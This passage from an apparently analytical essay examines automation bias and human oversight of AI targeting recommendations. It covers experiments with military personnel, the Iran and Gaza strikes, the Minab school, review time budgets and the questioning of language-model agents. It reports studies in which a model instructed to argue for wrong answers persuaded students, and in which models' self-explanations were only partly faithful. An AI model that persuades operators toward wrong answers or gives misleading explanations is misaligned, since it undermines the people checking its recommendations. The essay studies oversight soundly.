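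After the participant's first answer, an adviser usually offered its own identification, always without giving a reason, and the participant could keep the answer or change it. The researchers presented the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They randomized whether the advice was right.

The table covers the easier rounds in which the adviser was an AI. In these rounds, participants could check the advice against the picture.

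| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not change their answer when the AI was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |

These percentages are shares of all rounds, including those in which following the AI could not have been a mistake. For just the rounds in which the AI's advice was wrong, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate automation bias rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

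The difference between the cadets and the civilians remained after the statistical model adjusted for practice scores. The adjustment matters because the civilians did little better than chance in practice, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The real difference may be even larger. Wrong advice can mislead only someone whose first answer was right, and if the cadets did as well in the main rounds as in practice, their first answers were right more often than the civilians' were.

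Why the cadets did better is less clear. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) credits their training. Kahn and colleagues think training probably helped but acknowledge that they can't prove it, because nobody assigned some cadets to AI training and others to none. The cadets scored nearly twice as high as the civilians on a short test of AI knowledge, but a broader index of knowledge, familiarity and experience with AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice. The cadets may instead have been more motivated or more used to sticking to a decision.

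The two groups also took part three years apart. The civilians, from nine countries, took part in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets in May 2025. People's willingness to take an AI's advice could easily have changed in that time. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap doesn't matter much because identifying an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology, which is true but doesn't rule out such a change. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

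A trust questionnaire alone would have been a poor guide to how often these cadets followed wrong advice. They scored slightly higher than the civilians on trust in AI (0.61 against 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1) but followed wrong advice less than half as often.

### How much reluctance the cadets showed

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets and civilians were both much more prone to algorithm aversion than to automation bias, and that the two groups were equally averse. The figures don't support this well, because the count of averse responses seems to include people who agreed with the AI.

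Each cadet had five easier rounds, and an AI gave advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, so 236 cadets should have had about 524 easier rounds with AI advice. The paper reports 516, so its count must include rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who correctly identified an enemy plane, received the same answer from the AI and kept it would count as rejecting correct advice.

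If the AI was right in half the rounds, the cadets changed their answers in about 11% of the rounds with right advice (about 29 of 258), and the civilians in about 10% (about 78 of 796). But the cadets probably had fewer mistakes to correct. If both groups made errors as often as they did in practice, the cadets corrected about half of theirs on the AI's advice and the civilians about a fifth. The estimate for cadets is rough and could easily be off by 20 points, but it suggests that they were better than the civilians at accepting right advice as well as at rejecting wrong advice.

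Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that, even then, participants may have kept their first answer just because they were confident in it, not because they distrusted the machine. The comparison with the human analyst is more informative and shows no sign of aversion to the AI. Cadets changed their answers about as often for the AI (6.5%) as for the analyst (6.1%).

### The effect of calling an adviser well tested

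The cadets paid more attention to the adviser's credentials than to whether it was a machine. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the researchers described the adviser as well tested and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. For civilians the figures were 11.7% and 11.4%. The paper's summary statistics list the cadets' overall rate as 14%, which is inconsistent with the cadets' two figures because it is higher than both, so the ratio between those two figures is more useful than their size.

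Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of good calibration. An operator should give more weight to a well-tested system, but in the experiment the researchers chose right and wrong advice at random for both kinds of adviser, so the description was unrelated to accuracy. The cadets were responding to an unsupported claim they could not check. An officer with the same habit would give more weight to an agent's "high confidence", even if the vendor had never compared that phrase with the agent's results.

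### Differences from a targeting screen

The West Point adviser was right half the time, which is no better than chance when there are two possible answers. A participant could have ignored it completely, and so shown no automation bias, without losing accuracy. Real systems are right far more often, which makes their advice harder to reject when it is wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy.

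The cadets also formed their own opinion before they saw the advice, whereas the analyst in the warehouse example sees the agent's recommendation first. Committing to an opinion beforehand may have helped keep the cadets' error rate low. A headquarters could do the same by showing analysts the evidence and asking for their judgment before revealing the agent's recommendation, although this would take time and the experiment did not test whether it helps.

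The experiment could not detect errors of omission either, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert. If the warehouse agent does not flag a nearby clinic, an analyst who has come to expect such warnings may not check for clinics.

### Australian trainees deciding whether to shoot

An experiment funded by the Australian Army tested labels of the kind that computer-vision models draw on video. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 trainee officers act as the gunner of a remotely controlled weapon protecting a reconnaissance party. Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared with a weapon, a camera or a phone. Trainees could click a mouse to fire, but the rules allowed this only after positively identifying hostile intent.

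Some clips had no labels, and others had boxes and labels imitating those of Athena AI, an object-recognition program. Neither right nor wrong labels had a statistically significant effect on whether the trainees made the correct decision.

Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees trusted their own eyes. The researchers had also warned them that labels could be wrong, which may have led them to ignore the labels altogether. Warnings often had a similar effect on the civilians in Bo and colleagues' study.

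The trainees did not identify objects very reliably by sight, though. For the sharper version of one set of clips, the published estimates imply that trainees decided correctly about 93% of the time when the stranger carried a rifle, but only about 29% of the time when the stranger carried a camera. (This assumes a standard logistic model and averages over the other features of the clips.) They usually fired at a person with a camera. Correct labels could have prevented many of these mistakes if the trainees had not ignored them.

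The sample was too small to rule out a useful effect. Average accuracy on the same clips was about 70%, and given the margin of error, correct labels could have moved it to anywhere between 61% and 78%. The finding also applies best to things an operator can see. An analyst can check the drone picture to see whether a vehicle is a military truck, much as the trainees could look at the stranger's hands, but no picture shows what is inside the warehouse.

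### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published online in July in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, comes closest to the decision about the warehouse. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. In *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, Shereshevsky, Gross and Shandler planned for personnel to assess intelligence on targets that came either from AI or from human analysts.

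Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. The difference was largest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Shereshevsky adds that the team found no evidence of automation bias in this setting, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

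This is good evidence that military personnel can prefer a person's advice to a machine's, but it doesn't show that the preference was a mistake. If the participants believed that intelligence officers checked their sources more carefully than the software did, they had a reason to demand more from the software before approving a strike that would kill civilians.

The evidence on automation bias is weaker, because comparing two sources can't show whether people follow either too readily. Suppose officers approve 80% of mistaken strikes when a colleague proposes them and 70% when software does. They would appear averse to the software even though they approved most of its mistakes. To detect automation bias, researchers need to include recommendations that participants could notice are wrong, as at West Point. Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky reports how often the recommendations were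 wrong or how accurate the participants' decisions were.

Participants in an experiment also know that researchers are watching and that nobody will die. Press reports describe the opposite behavior in war, with Israeli operators approving targets in as little as 20 seconds.

The West Point cadets did not show the Israeli participants' preference for human advice, probably partly because the stakes differed. Cadets lost nothing if they misidentified an aircraft, whereas the Israeli personnel had to consider an estimate of civilian harm, and their preference was strongest when that harm was high. The decisions also differed, since the cadets were revising their own answers and the Israelis were approving or refusing a strike that someone else proposed. Nationality and experience of war may also have contributed.

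### What "explainable AI" meant in the Israeli experiments

According to the abstract, adding "explainable AI" features reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluations of the system's recommendations. Shereshevsky makes the stronger claim that more detailed information eliminated the difference between human and machine advice.

The features seem to have been evidence about the target, not an explanation of how the software reached its recommendation. A commenter on Schneier's post, citing pages of the paper, describes them as three points of source data added to each scenario in the second experiment. In the warehouse example, these would be the three cited sources. Such a list could help an operator judge the target even if a conventional program produced it. Nothing in these accounts suggests that a language model wrote any of the text.

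If the source data appeared only in the second experiment, as the comment implies, the reduction in aversion comes from comparing two experiments. Their participants or scenarios might also have differed, so the source data may not have caused all of the reduction.

The difference in approvals between human and machine advice may have shrunk because participants approved more of the software's strikes, or because they looked harder at the evidence and approved fewer of the intelligence officers' strikes. More approvals of the software's strikes would be an improvement only if the additional approvals were mostly correct.

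Still, the result gives some support for showing operators the evidence. People who distrust a conclusion that a machine gives without evidence have little to go on except their opinion of machines. With three pieces of evidence, they can base the decision on the target instead, and it matters less who assembled the evidence. The intelligence may still be false or out of date, and survey participants have no archive to check it against.

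Some of the variation between participants had nothing to do with the evidence. The same commenter reports that men, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful toward the adversary approved more strikes. If so, a commander can't rely on the approval rate to tell whether an explanation improves decisions, because the rate also depends on who is deciding.

### Senior officers' stated trust

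In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 using a conjoint experiment. Participants in such an experiment consider hypothetical cases whose features vary at random, which lets the researcher estimate how much each feature affects their answers. These cases concerned AI that would advise on strategic decisions, such as whether to use force abroad.

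Officers trusted the AI more when its use was non-lethal, when it was precise and when a person kept some control over it. International oversight also increased their trust, as did a better balance between mission success and harm to civilians and soldiers. Lushenko argues that this contradicts earlier claims that service members defer to machines uncritically.

The survey shows that officers draw distinctions when they think about AI in general. But automation bias occurs while people work, often without their noticing, and an officer who wants human control may still approve a recommendation unread after handling dozens of others that morning.

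### Serving officers and language models

None of the AI advisers at West Point, in Australia or in Lushenko's survey was a language model. Participants at West Point saw only one or two fixed sentences and could not ask the adviser anything, though Defense One describes it as a chatbot.

Theater army staff officers from US Army Northern Command have worked with language models in trials at the US Army War College. According to an article in Military Strategy Magazine, this work showed that the models lacked reliable computation, real geospatial reasoning and dependable long-term memory. The article therefore questions whether agents built only on language models are suitable for planning campaigns. An agent that can call a calculator and mapping software avoids some of these weaknesses, and models have improved quickly. The findings cover the models' abilities, but not whether the officers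 could tell a sound plan from a faulty one by reading the model's reasons.

No published experiment appears to have given military participants a language model's rationale and tested whether they understood the recommendation. The evidence that rationales increase reliance without improving decisions therefore comes from civilians. The cadets' results give some reason to hope that officers would be harder to mislead, but the cadets faced bare assertions about aircraft, which are easier to resist than a well-written argument about a warehouse.

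The West Point experiment would need only small changes to serve as a first test. Some participants would get the same advice with a sentence or two of rationale from a language model, such as "the straight wings and square tail match the enemy type". In the easier rounds, they could check the whole rationale against the picture, so it ought to help them catch wrong advice, as it did with logic questions. In the harder rounds, the model could describe a feature that the participant can't see, just as an analyst who doesn't open the sources can't check most of the warehouse rationale. If cadets accepted wrong advice more often in those rounds, that would show how a rationale affects people who can't check it.

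## How much scrutiny the pace of operations allows

The West Point cadets had either ten or seven seconds to compare an aircraft's wings and tail with what they had learned. An officer using an agent's rationale needs longer to read it and open its sources to check it.

### A time budget

The times in this table are illustrative. People read English non-fiction at about 240 words a minute, so a 250-word rationale takes about a minute to read. Opening three sources and finding the right passages might take another six minutes. The last row adds 23 minutes to look for evidence the agent did not use, such as a recent photograph or a business record.

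| Check | Time per case | Staff time for 1,000 cases | Time for each of 20 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glance and approve | 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | 17 minutes |
| Read the rationale | 1 minute | 17 hours | 50 minutes |
| Read it and open three sources | 7 minutes | 117 hours | 5.8 hours |
| Also look for new evidence | 30 minutes | 500 hours | 25 hours |

Twenty people could read 1,000 rationales and open every source within one working day, but they would not have time that day to look for new evidence as well. Someone with only 20 seconds for a case can read about a third of the rationale and cannot complete the seven-minute check.

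A staff can divide the work of reading the model's explanations, but one commander may have to approve every strike. At a minute each, 1,000 approvals would take almost 17 hours. The commander would therefore rely on the staff's checks.

The time available for each decision also depends on the target. Staff can examine a planned target, such as a bridge or the warehouse, weeks before an attack. A fleeting target, such as a missile launcher on a truck, may be gone in ten minutes, and adding staff doesn't extend that time.

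Even a manageable workload can leave too little time for fleeting targets, because recommendations have to wait their turn. Suppose one officer needs seven minutes per review on average, and cases arrive at random. By a standard formula, which assumes that review times also vary randomly, the average time from a case's arrival to the decision is

7 / (1 − ρ) minutes

where ρ is the share of the officer's time that reviews take up. An officer who is busy half the time decides after 14 minutes on average, and one who is busy 90% of the time after 70 minutes. Several officers sharing one queue would do better, but a headquarters that wants quick and careful decisions still has to keep some reviewers free.

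### Strike tempo in Iran

The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before Maven. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes the tempo as more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 Iraq invasion. The two comparisons must use different baselines, because the first implies about 100 targets a day before Maven and the second implies under 500.

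*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the White House counted more than 13,000 targets over 38 days, or about 340 a day. Giving each target the seven-minute check would take 40 hours of staff time a day, or two hours for each of 20 people. Kane and Chaudhry also cite a claim from Manson's book that the program can reach 5,000 targets in a day. Checking that many would take 73 people working eight-hour shifts without a break.

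These figures count targets rather than decisions made that day. Planners had prepared some of the targets long before, and the figures leave out any recommendations that staff reviewed and rejected. They also don't show how long anyone spent on a case. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, testified that the time needed to synchronize targeting in the region fell from weeks to hours. That doesn't show how long anyone spent on a case either, because much of the saving could have come from faster coordination between units, without any reduction in checking.

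Accounts also differ on what the language model did. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command, which ran the campaign, used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets.

### Twenty-second approvals in Gaza

The best-known report of hurried approval concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call published an investigation based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They reported that the system had marked as many as 37,000 people. Officers spent about 20 seconds on each before authorizing a strike, mostly to confirm that the person was a man, although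 they knew from a sample that about one in ten markings was wrong. Such a check would miss nearly all of these errors, because a man wrongly marked as a fighter would pass it.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and pointed to directives that require analysts to examine each target independently. The denial doesn't settle the matter, because the officers were describing actual practice, which may have differed from the directives.

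The 20-second figure comes from a few people's recollections of one stage of the process in one period of the war. Other steps came before a strike, including finding the man and estimating how many civilians were with him, though the officers described the estimates as crude. Records of how long each name stayed on an officer's screen could settle much of the dispute, but nobody has published any.

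Lavender reportedly produced scores rather than written explanations. Written explanations would have helped little at that pace, because officers would have had time to read only about the first 80 words of each.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian harm, counts at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children, and some other counts are higher. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had hit the school with two cruise missiles, and found reasonable grounds to believe the attack was a war crime. The United States has not officially accepted responsibility, but it has acknowledged that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a nearby base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

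The school building was once part of a military base. Klare reports that, according to Central Command's preliminary assessment, American intelligence maps did not show that the building had been converted to civilian use. Officials told The New York Times in March that the cause was probably human error and not new technology. Central Command declined to comment on whether AI had a role, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

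Later Bloomberg reporting, summarized in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), attributed a larger role to AI. People involved in the military's internal review told Bloomberg that official records still labeled the site a Revolutionary Guards facility, that Maven then recommended attacking it on the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the strike. As of October 23, the Pentagon had not published its findings.

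Reports from March onward agree about the outdated record. The claim that Maven recommended the school is less well supported, because it relies on unnamed sources and no published official finding confirms it. Even if Maven did recommend the school, nobody has shown that this changed the outcome, since planners using the same record without Maven could have chosen the same building. David Petraeus, a retired general, has said he believes a person made the final decision, but the software could still have influenced that person.

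None of these accounts mentions a written rationale either. If an agent had written one from the official record, it would probably have cited the record correctly, and an officer who opened the citation would have found the Revolutionary Guards label. The seven-minute check could therefore have missed the school, which a recent photograph or a public map would have been more likely to reveal.

It is also unclear whether haste on the day was the problem, because the school was a fixed building that analysts could have examined at any time in the preceding years. But their workload did grow. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, citing The Washington Post, reports that officials added hundreds of locations to potential target lists in the weeks before the attack. It is unknown whether the school was one of them. Bloomberg reported that specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site,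 and linked this to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role.

Five witnesses appeared before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives, on September 16, with Minab in the background. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026) lists staff from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment among them. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. This was expert opinion, not a measurement, but the time limits support it, because an officer with only 20 seconds can refuse a target but has almost no chance of finding a reason to.

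### Experiments on time pressure

Experiments give mixed results on how time limits affect people who have a machine's advice. In 2024 Emely Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumor cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. The AI made them more accurate overall, but in 7% of cases its wrong advice led them to abandon a correct first answer. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but it seemed to make the experts rely more heavily on bad advice when they followed it.

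Charvi Rastogi and colleagues found in 2022 that people predicting students' results were less influenced by an AI's wrong predictions when they had more time. In a 2024 study by Siddharth Swaroop and colleagues, people solved logic puzzles with several kinds of AI help. Time pressure changed which kinds were most useful, and people's use of the help depended strongly on their tendency to over-rely on it. Two analysts who each have 90 seconds to decide may therefore need different kinds of help.

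The participants were not soldiers judging targets, and the pathologists, like the West Point cadets, formed an opinion before they saw the advice. These results give reason to expect some harm from time pressure, but a commander can't use them to estimate how many more wrong targets a staff would approve with one minute per case instead of seven.

### The Air Force trials

The US Air Force has compared software with staff at writing courses of action, which are plans such as which aircraft to send against a threat. After an early trial in 2025, Major General Robert Claude reported that the software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while the human team produced three in about 16 minutes. Not all of the software's options were viable. The Air Force reported that in a later round, 97% of the best software's options were viable. People working without it took about 19 minutes, and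 48% of their options were viable.

The later comparison overstates the software's advantage because it compares the best software with the human teams as a whole. Still, if it is even roughly right, a commander who insisted on human-written plans for safety would often get worse plans.

The trials also show that the work shifts to checking plans. If an officer needed seven minutes to check each plan, ten plans would take 70 minutes, over four times as long as the staff spent writing three. If each plan had an independent 3% chance of being unviable, the chance that at least one of the ten was unviable would be 26%. The officer could save time by comparing only the top two or three, but would then depend on the software's ranking. The viability figures don't measure how well officers can spot unviable plans, which they would need to do in a real operation.

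### Checking targets before the operation

If staff start checking planned targets early, they avoid most of the time pressure. The 30-minute check takes 500 hours for 1,000 targets, or one hour a day for each of 20 people over five working weeks. On the day of the attack, they would only need to look for changes since the last check.

Central Command has moved in this direction since Minab. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarizes Bloomberg's reporting, describes dozens of changes to Maven, which can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts determine whether a building is civilian. Central Command has also added more open-source intelligence and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. The changes are sensible, but Maven still can't correct the official databases. Unless an analyst sees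 the warning and someone fixes the record, the next search may return the same error.

In July, three House members introduced a bill that would make one such check mandatory. It would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). If the accounts of Minab are right, the faulty source there was an official military record, and nothing suggests that AI wrote it. A commander could have consulted that record, satisfied a loosely worded version of the rule and still struck the school. The rule would work better if it required the second source to be recent and independent of the first.

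The software can also be tested beforehand, but the Pentagon has put time pressure on that too. Kane and Chaudhry point out that its January strategy requires leading models to be adopted within 30 days of their release. They argue that operators will learn to distrust a model whose weaknesses nobody has identified, and will work around it. Operators might instead trust it too much, since a new model may write more persuasively than its predecessor before anyone knows where it fails.

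### Limits on cases and forced pauses

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, signed a letter asking Congress to ensure that operators have "enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment". A rule could, for example, limit how many recommendations a person may review in a day.

U.S. federal rules set such a limit for cervical cancer screening. A laboratory worker may screen no more than 100 slides in 24 hours and must take at least eight hours to screen that many, or about five minutes per slide. A targeting officer who spent six hours of a shift on seven-minute checks could handle 51 recommendations, so 1,000 would require 20 officers.

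The minimum review time matters as much as the maximum number of targets. Without it, an officer could approve 51 targets in 17 minutes and stay within the limit. A commander short of staff would have to accept fewer strikes and might be tempted to raise the limit during the busiest days of a war, when errors are probably most likely.

Software can also force a pause on each case. In the 2021 study *To Trust or to Think*, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three designs meant to stop people from quickly accepting an AI's recommendation. One made people wait 30 seconds for the recommendation, another made them make their own decision before seeing it, and a third showed it only on request. Taken together, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing a recommendation and explanation immediately. Participants liked the most effective designs least, and participants who enjoy effortful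 thinking benefited most.

Locking the approval button until the operator enters the date of the oldest evidence would be better than imposing a 30-second pause. The pause would take only 25 minutes per person if 20 people shared 1,000 cases, but an operator could spend it looking at another window. In the warehouse case, entering the date would take less than a minute and expose the main weakness. Operators would still need a way to override the lock for fleeting targets, and their superiors would need to see how often they did so.

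### Map symbols in place of text

Another approach is to make the explanation faster to read. Nias, Baddol and colleagues, in *Symbolic Mediation of Language-Based Decision Support in Tactical Contexts*, propose software that picks out the main points of a language model's answer and draws them as standard military map symbols. The full text stays beside the map. If the software can't infer a symbol reliably, it shows none, and the gap alerts the operator to something ambiguous or missing in the text. The design has not yet been tested with users, and the paper does not claim that it improves decisions.

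An officer who knows the symbols can read one at a glance, so they could help with fleeting targets. But the software derives the symbols from the model's text and can repeat its errors. The warehouse rationale confidently describes an ammunition store, so the software would probably produce an ammunition symbol, with no sign that the best evidence is three years old. The designers allow for custom symbols, and one for the age of the evidence would probably help the analyst more than one for the type of building. A blank space is also risky if a hurried officer takes it to mean that nothing is there.

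### When delay costs lives

Defenders of speed reply that a missile launcher left alone while officers read may kill people too. Whether a check is worth the delay depends on both kinds of error. Let p be the probability that the recommendation is wrong, c the share of wrong recommendations that the check catches, H the harm of a wrong strike, q the probability that a real target escapes during the check, and B the harm if it does. The check is then worthwhile on average if

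p × c × H > (1 − p) × q × B

Suppose one strike recommendation in ten is wrong and a check catches half of the errors. A warehouse has perhaps a 2% chance of being emptied during the check, so checking is worthwhile if a wrong strike does more than 0.36 times as much harm as missing the warehouse's contents. A launcher might have a 60% chance of escaping, so a wrong strike would have to do almost 11 times as much harm as missing the launcher for checking to be worthwhile.

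So the reply is strong for launchers but weak for buildings. The legal duty to take feasible precautions allows for some of this difference, since less is feasible in five minutes than in five weeks. That doesn't justify approving a fleeting target just because the software recommends it. The launcher is often visible on live video, which the officer can check faster than any rationale.

Machines might also free up time for the hard cases. According to CSIS, Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, told an interviewer that before such technology, analysts spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analyzing it. In an eight-hour shift, that is about 14 minutes of analysis. Halving the time spent on data would leave more than four hours.

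But that assumes commanders keep their analysts. About 20 people using Maven matched an Iraq-era targeting cell of more than 2,000. If Cukor's rough figure applied to all 2,000, together they did as much analysis as 60 people working on it full time. The 20 Maven users could do only a third as much, even if they spent their whole day on analysis. A commander who uses the software to shrink the staff may therefore end up with less human analysis than before, even though each analyst has more time for it.

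## Questioning the agent before acting

An analyst who has a few minutes to spend on the warehouse could use them to question the agent, as commanders question their staff. This is easy to do because most agents already take typed questions. How much the analyst learns depends on how the agent produces its answers and on whether anything outside the model can confirm them.

### What happens when an operator asks why

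If the analyst types "Why do you think this is an ammunition store?", the software adds the question to the end of the conversation, which already contains the original request, some or all of the search results and the four-sentence rationale. It then sends the whole text back to the model, which writes a new answer the same way it wrote the rationale. The model has no record of its earlier computation to look up, and even its working notes may be missing, since some systems delete them after each answer.

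Because the agent's rationale is already in the conversation, the agent will most likely answer questions by repeating the same reasons in other words. An analyst can easily mistake this repetition for confirmation.

The agent's answer can still be informative. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two heart patients who differed in one or two respects. Five other language models predicted each model's answer to the second case, with and without seeing its explanation of its answer to the first. The explanations eliminated 11% to 37% of the prediction errors. They helped more than other models' explanations of the same answer, even when those models were stronger, so a model's explanations seem to contain some information about its own tendencies. But 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors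 to the wrong answer.

A staff officer asked to explain an assessment is also partly reconstructing the reasons, as the experiments with switched photographs showed. But the officer signs the assessment, may have to defend it again next month and can lose a post if it was careless. The agent faces no such consequences, so the people who built, bought or relied on it have to answer for what it writes. The agent's explanation is easier to test in one respect, because the software can run the agent again without the imagery report to see whether its answer changes, while an officer can't forget the report on request.

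### Answers that something else can confirm

A plain "why?" invites the agent to repeat itself. More specific questions can produce answers that an analyst can check.

| Question | Useful answer | What to check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Why this building and not the one next door? | A difference between the two | Documents and pictures of both |
| What would change your mind? | A specific fact | A new run with that fact changed |
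| What speaks against it? | Documents that suggest civilian use | Those documents and a separate search |
| What did you not look at? | Sources it could have searched | The log and the archive's index |

Comparing the warehouse with the building next door helps expose weak evidence. If trucks also stop next door at night, the truck stops are no reason to pick the warehouse. A model is least suited to answering what the agent missed, because it has no information about documents that its searches never returned. An analyst would do better to read the log and the index.

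Models are also poor at stating what would change their answers. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to make predictions, such as whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, and then to name a change that would reverse the prediction. They tested each change by giving the altered house to the same model in a new session. OpenAI's o3 always named a change that worked. But when the change had to raise the predicted price above $1.5 million, 46% of the time it proposed the largest house possible, with five bedrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. Similarly, a model could correctly say that a report of a school would take the warehouse off the list, without telling the operator what smaller change would be enough. When asked for the smallest sufficient change, o3 gave answers that worked only about 40% of the time on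 one set of questions.

Those models are old, and larger models seem to do better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-weight models and found that each doubling in size went with a 12-point rise in the share of proposed changes that reversed the model's answer. Telling a model to identify its reasons first made its changes look more like those a person would choose, but they reversed its answer less often. An analyst therefore can't judge a proposed change by how sensible it sounds.

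### What conversation does to decisions

Marusich and colleagues found that written rationales mostly raised reliance without improving accuracy. Some hoped that letting people ask questions would help. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) cites a review which found that few studies have compared conversation with other forms of explanation.

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment in which 306 people judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Some saw only the advice. Others could also explore explanations on a dashboard, in a scripted conversation or in a free conversation with an agent built on GPT-4. One version of the scripted conversation steered people back to the reasons they had given for their first decision.

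| Help with the advice | Final accuracy | Agreed with the AI | Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | Average session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 74% | 57% | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 65% | 86% | 29% | 34 min |
| Scripted conversation | 67% | 89% | 23% | 52 min |
| Scripted, using own reasons | 64% | 85% | 26% | 45 min |
| Free conversation | 63% | 89% | 11% | 62 min |

The differences in accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.059), but the loss of correct first answers is too large to be explained that way. When the AI disagreed with a correct first answer, people who talked freely with the agent nearly always gave it up. They were also the worst at identifying which factors drove the AI's predictions. The conversations added about 40 minutes to the session, or up to four minutes per application.

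This case should have favored conversation, because the agent could use real calculations of what had influenced each prediction, unlike the agent in the warehouse example. However, He and colleagues added the free-conversation group outside their preregistered plan, so its members may have differed from those in the other groups.

In one experiment from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), 420 students answered questions on science, logic and probability. Each then discussed their most confident correct answer with a language model instructed to argue for the wrong one. The conversation changed their answer 42% of the time, compared with 17% for a one-line hint with no argument.

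Each student had already received the model's advice on four other questions. When the researchers revealed the correct answers along the way, students who had seen the model get all four wrong followed its advice 21% of the time, compared with 67% for those who had seen it get all four right. Without that feedback, students who conversed with the model followed its advice 48% of the time if its four earlier answers had been wrong and 38% if they had been right, a difference that could be due to chance. Analysts who seldom learn what was inside a building are in much the same position as the students who got no feedback.

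An honest agent has no instructions to persuade, so it would probably mislead people less often. But if it recommends the wrong building and must explain why, it will also argue for a wrong answer.

Longer exchanges aren't always more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), conversations averaging seven turns changed political opinions 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message from the same model did. But in one of Jones and colleagues' experiments, people who exchanged more messages were slightly less likely to give in, perhaps because people with more doubts argue longer.

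The amount of information in each reply may matter more than the number of turns. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI changed opinions more than champion debaters did. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it lost its advantage over debaters who had extra coaching, although its conversations had as many turns as before. A headquarters could limit the agent's answers to about 50 words, so that the analyst has fewer claims to check and more time to check them.

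Skilled questioning can still draw correct facts from a model whose first answer is wrong. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people who questioned a language model did worse overall than the model alone, but in 72 cases they answered correctly although the model's first answer was wrong. Some had drawn out the relevant facts by probing. Operators may not probe, however. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which explanations and sources made people less willing to ask follow-up questions. It also cites research in which people became better at spotting flawed claims when they had to answer questions that made them reason about the model's answer. So it may help if the software also questions the analyst, for instance by asking when anyone last saw the earth banks.

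### When the agent changes its answer

Analysts often test a colleague by expressing doubt, but a language model's reaction to doubt is hard to interpret. In a 2023 experiment by Laban and colleagues, ten models reversed 46% of their answers when asked "are you sure?", according to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026). *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) reports that accuracy in the experiment fell by 17%.

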